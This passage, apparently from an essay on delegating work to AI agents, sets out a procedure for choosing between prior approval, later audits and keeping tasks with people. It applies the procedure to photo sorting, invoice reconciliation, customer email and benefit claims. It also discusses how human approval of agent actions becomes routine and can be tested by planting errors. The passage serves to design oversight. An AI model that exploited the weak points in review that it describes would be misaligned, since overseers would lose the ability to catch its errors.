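3. Otherwise, look for evidence of success that does not come from the agent. If there is none at a reasonable cost, a person keeps the task.
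4. Compare the detection delay plus the repair time with the recovery window. If a check would find errors early enough, let the agent act and audit its work afterwards. If not, a person or an exact automated check has to approve the action beforehand.
5. Start with a small batch, plant some errors to test the checks, and take the task back if a serious failure gets past them.

Applied to four common tasks, the procedure gives these results:

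| Task | Evidence from outside the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a photo archive | The owner's memory and the original files | Audit afterwards, but approve deletions |
| Reconciling invoices | Bank statements and purchase orders | Audit afterwards, but approve payments |
| Emailing customers | Account records | Approve beforehand, except for some standard messages |
| Screening benefit claims | Documents, interviews and a caseworker's judgement | A person keeps the decision |

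#### Sorting a photo archive

If the agent only adds labels or puts copies into albums, a mistake does little harm and the owner can correct it years later. If the agent mislabels 3% of photographs, checking 100 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Deleting duplicates is a separate task, because the owner may not miss a photograph until long after any backup has expired. The owner should approve deletions, or ordinary code should first confirm that an identical copy will remain. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent no permission to delete anything.

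#### Reconciling invoices

The agent matches invoices with payments and orders, and people can correct a wrong match until the accounts close at the end of the month. The agent doesn't produce the bank statements or orders, so people can find many of its errors by checking its matches against them. Comparing only the totals would miss swapped payments.

Suppose the agent matches 950 of 1,000 invoices and passes the other 50 to a clerk. If the clerk also rechecks 60 random matches before the month ends, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 5% of the agent's matches are wrong, but only a 45% chance when 1% are wrong. This check may be acceptable for bookkeeping but is too weak for paying suppliers, so payments need approval or an exact check of the payee and amount before the money is sent.

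#### Emailing customers

An email can't be taken back once a customer has read it, so a person has to check it before it is sent. That person should see the account record and the recipient's address beside the draft, because they can't tell from the draft alone whether the agent opened the wrong account.

Some messages are predictable enough for code to approve. In Holmström's billing example, an agent may send a standard reply about an invoice's status when the ledger entry matches, the wording is already approved and nothing suggests an exception. If there is a complaint, a sign of fraud or a claim of hardship, the case goes to a person. For a mailing to thousands of customers, a person can approve the wording and the recipient list once, then release a small batch.

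#### Screening benefit claims

A wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food or rent. The claimant may not know which rule or record caused it, and an appeal may take months, so the harm can occur long before the error is corrected. A caseworker could check the agent's recommendation, but that requires reading the claim almost as carefully as they would to decide it themselves. A person should therefore continue to decide these claims.

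The agent can still do parts of the job that are easy to verify, such as listing missing documents or adding up reported income. The caseworker should form a view of the claim before seeing any recommendation, to limit automation bias.

### Three objections

#### People fail silently too

Clerks mismatch invoices and caseworkers refuse valid claims, often without anyone noticing. A rule that requires proof of reliability from an AI agent but not from the people it would replace will leave people doing some tasks that the agent would do better. Bara's table has this weakness because it restricts AI on any task that is hard to verify, even though a person's work on that task is also hard to verify.

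The decision to hand over a task should depend on how many failures would be missed under each arrangement. Suppose clerks get 2% of invoices wrong and colleagues catch half of the errors in time, leaving 1% wrong. If an agent gets 3% wrong but checks catch 80% of those errors, 0.6% remain wrong, so the less accurate agent is the safer choice. The MASAI breast-screening trial made a comparison of this kind.

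Average error rates leave out some differences between caseworkers and an automated agent. Ten caseworkers will misread a rule in different ways, while one agent may misread it the same way in every claim. People can also question an instruction or remember an unusual case.

This objection changes the third step of the procedure. If nobody can easily verify the agent's work, the organisation should have experienced staff recheck a random sample of human and AI decisions without knowing which are which. A benefits office could do this with past claims before the agent's decisions affect anyone. If the agent clearly makes fewer serious errors, keeping the task with a person is no longer the cautious choice.

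#### Approval becomes routine

Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that many were sound. The important measure is the share of harmful requests that people approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate alone.

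People are still likely to approve carelessly when they have many items to review. Reading 1,000 emails a day for 20 seconds each takes more than five and a half hours, and the evidence on complacency suggests that attention will fade long before the end. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would help considerably. At the rate in Anthropic's data, that would mean about 8 requests in every 1,000 tool calls. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but independent experiments on monitoring support the same advice.

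The saving depends on labelling actions correctly, and how to label messages is still unsettled. It also depends on people reading the few requests that remain, which an organisation can test by planting errors in them. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, their approval offers little protection, and the organisation needs an exact check, a delay before the action takes effect, or a person who does the task from the start.

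#### Caution has a cost

Work that nobody delegates may not get done. Most people will never sort 20,000 photographs by hand, so if they don't delegate the job, they will have no albums rather than better ones. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than users give them. That may be true of the models' ability to finish tasks, but the claim rests largely on success rates and on sessions that Claude itself classified, which are weak evidence about failures that nobody noticed.

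An organization can compare the cost of a check with the harm it prevents. Suppose approving an email takes $1 of staff time, the agent gets 1% of emails wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those. Approval then prevents about one wrong email per 167 messages, so it pays only if a wrong email costs more than about $167. An invoice reminder sent to a customer who has already paid probably costs less than that, while a message that reveals someone's medical condition costs far more. The reminder can therefore go out without approval, even though both emails are irreversible.

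The harm done by caution is hardest to dismiss for benefit claims, because delay hurts the same people as wrong refusals. An office with a long backlog could let the agent approve the clearest claims and leave every refusal to a caseworker. Wrong approvals would cost public money, and recovering it could hurt the claimants, so the office would still have to audit a sample of the agent's approvals. Caseworkers would soon learn that they saw only claims the agent had not approved, which might make them more likely to refuse. The office could counter this by mixing in some unmarked claims that the agent would have approved and checking how often caseworkers refuse them.
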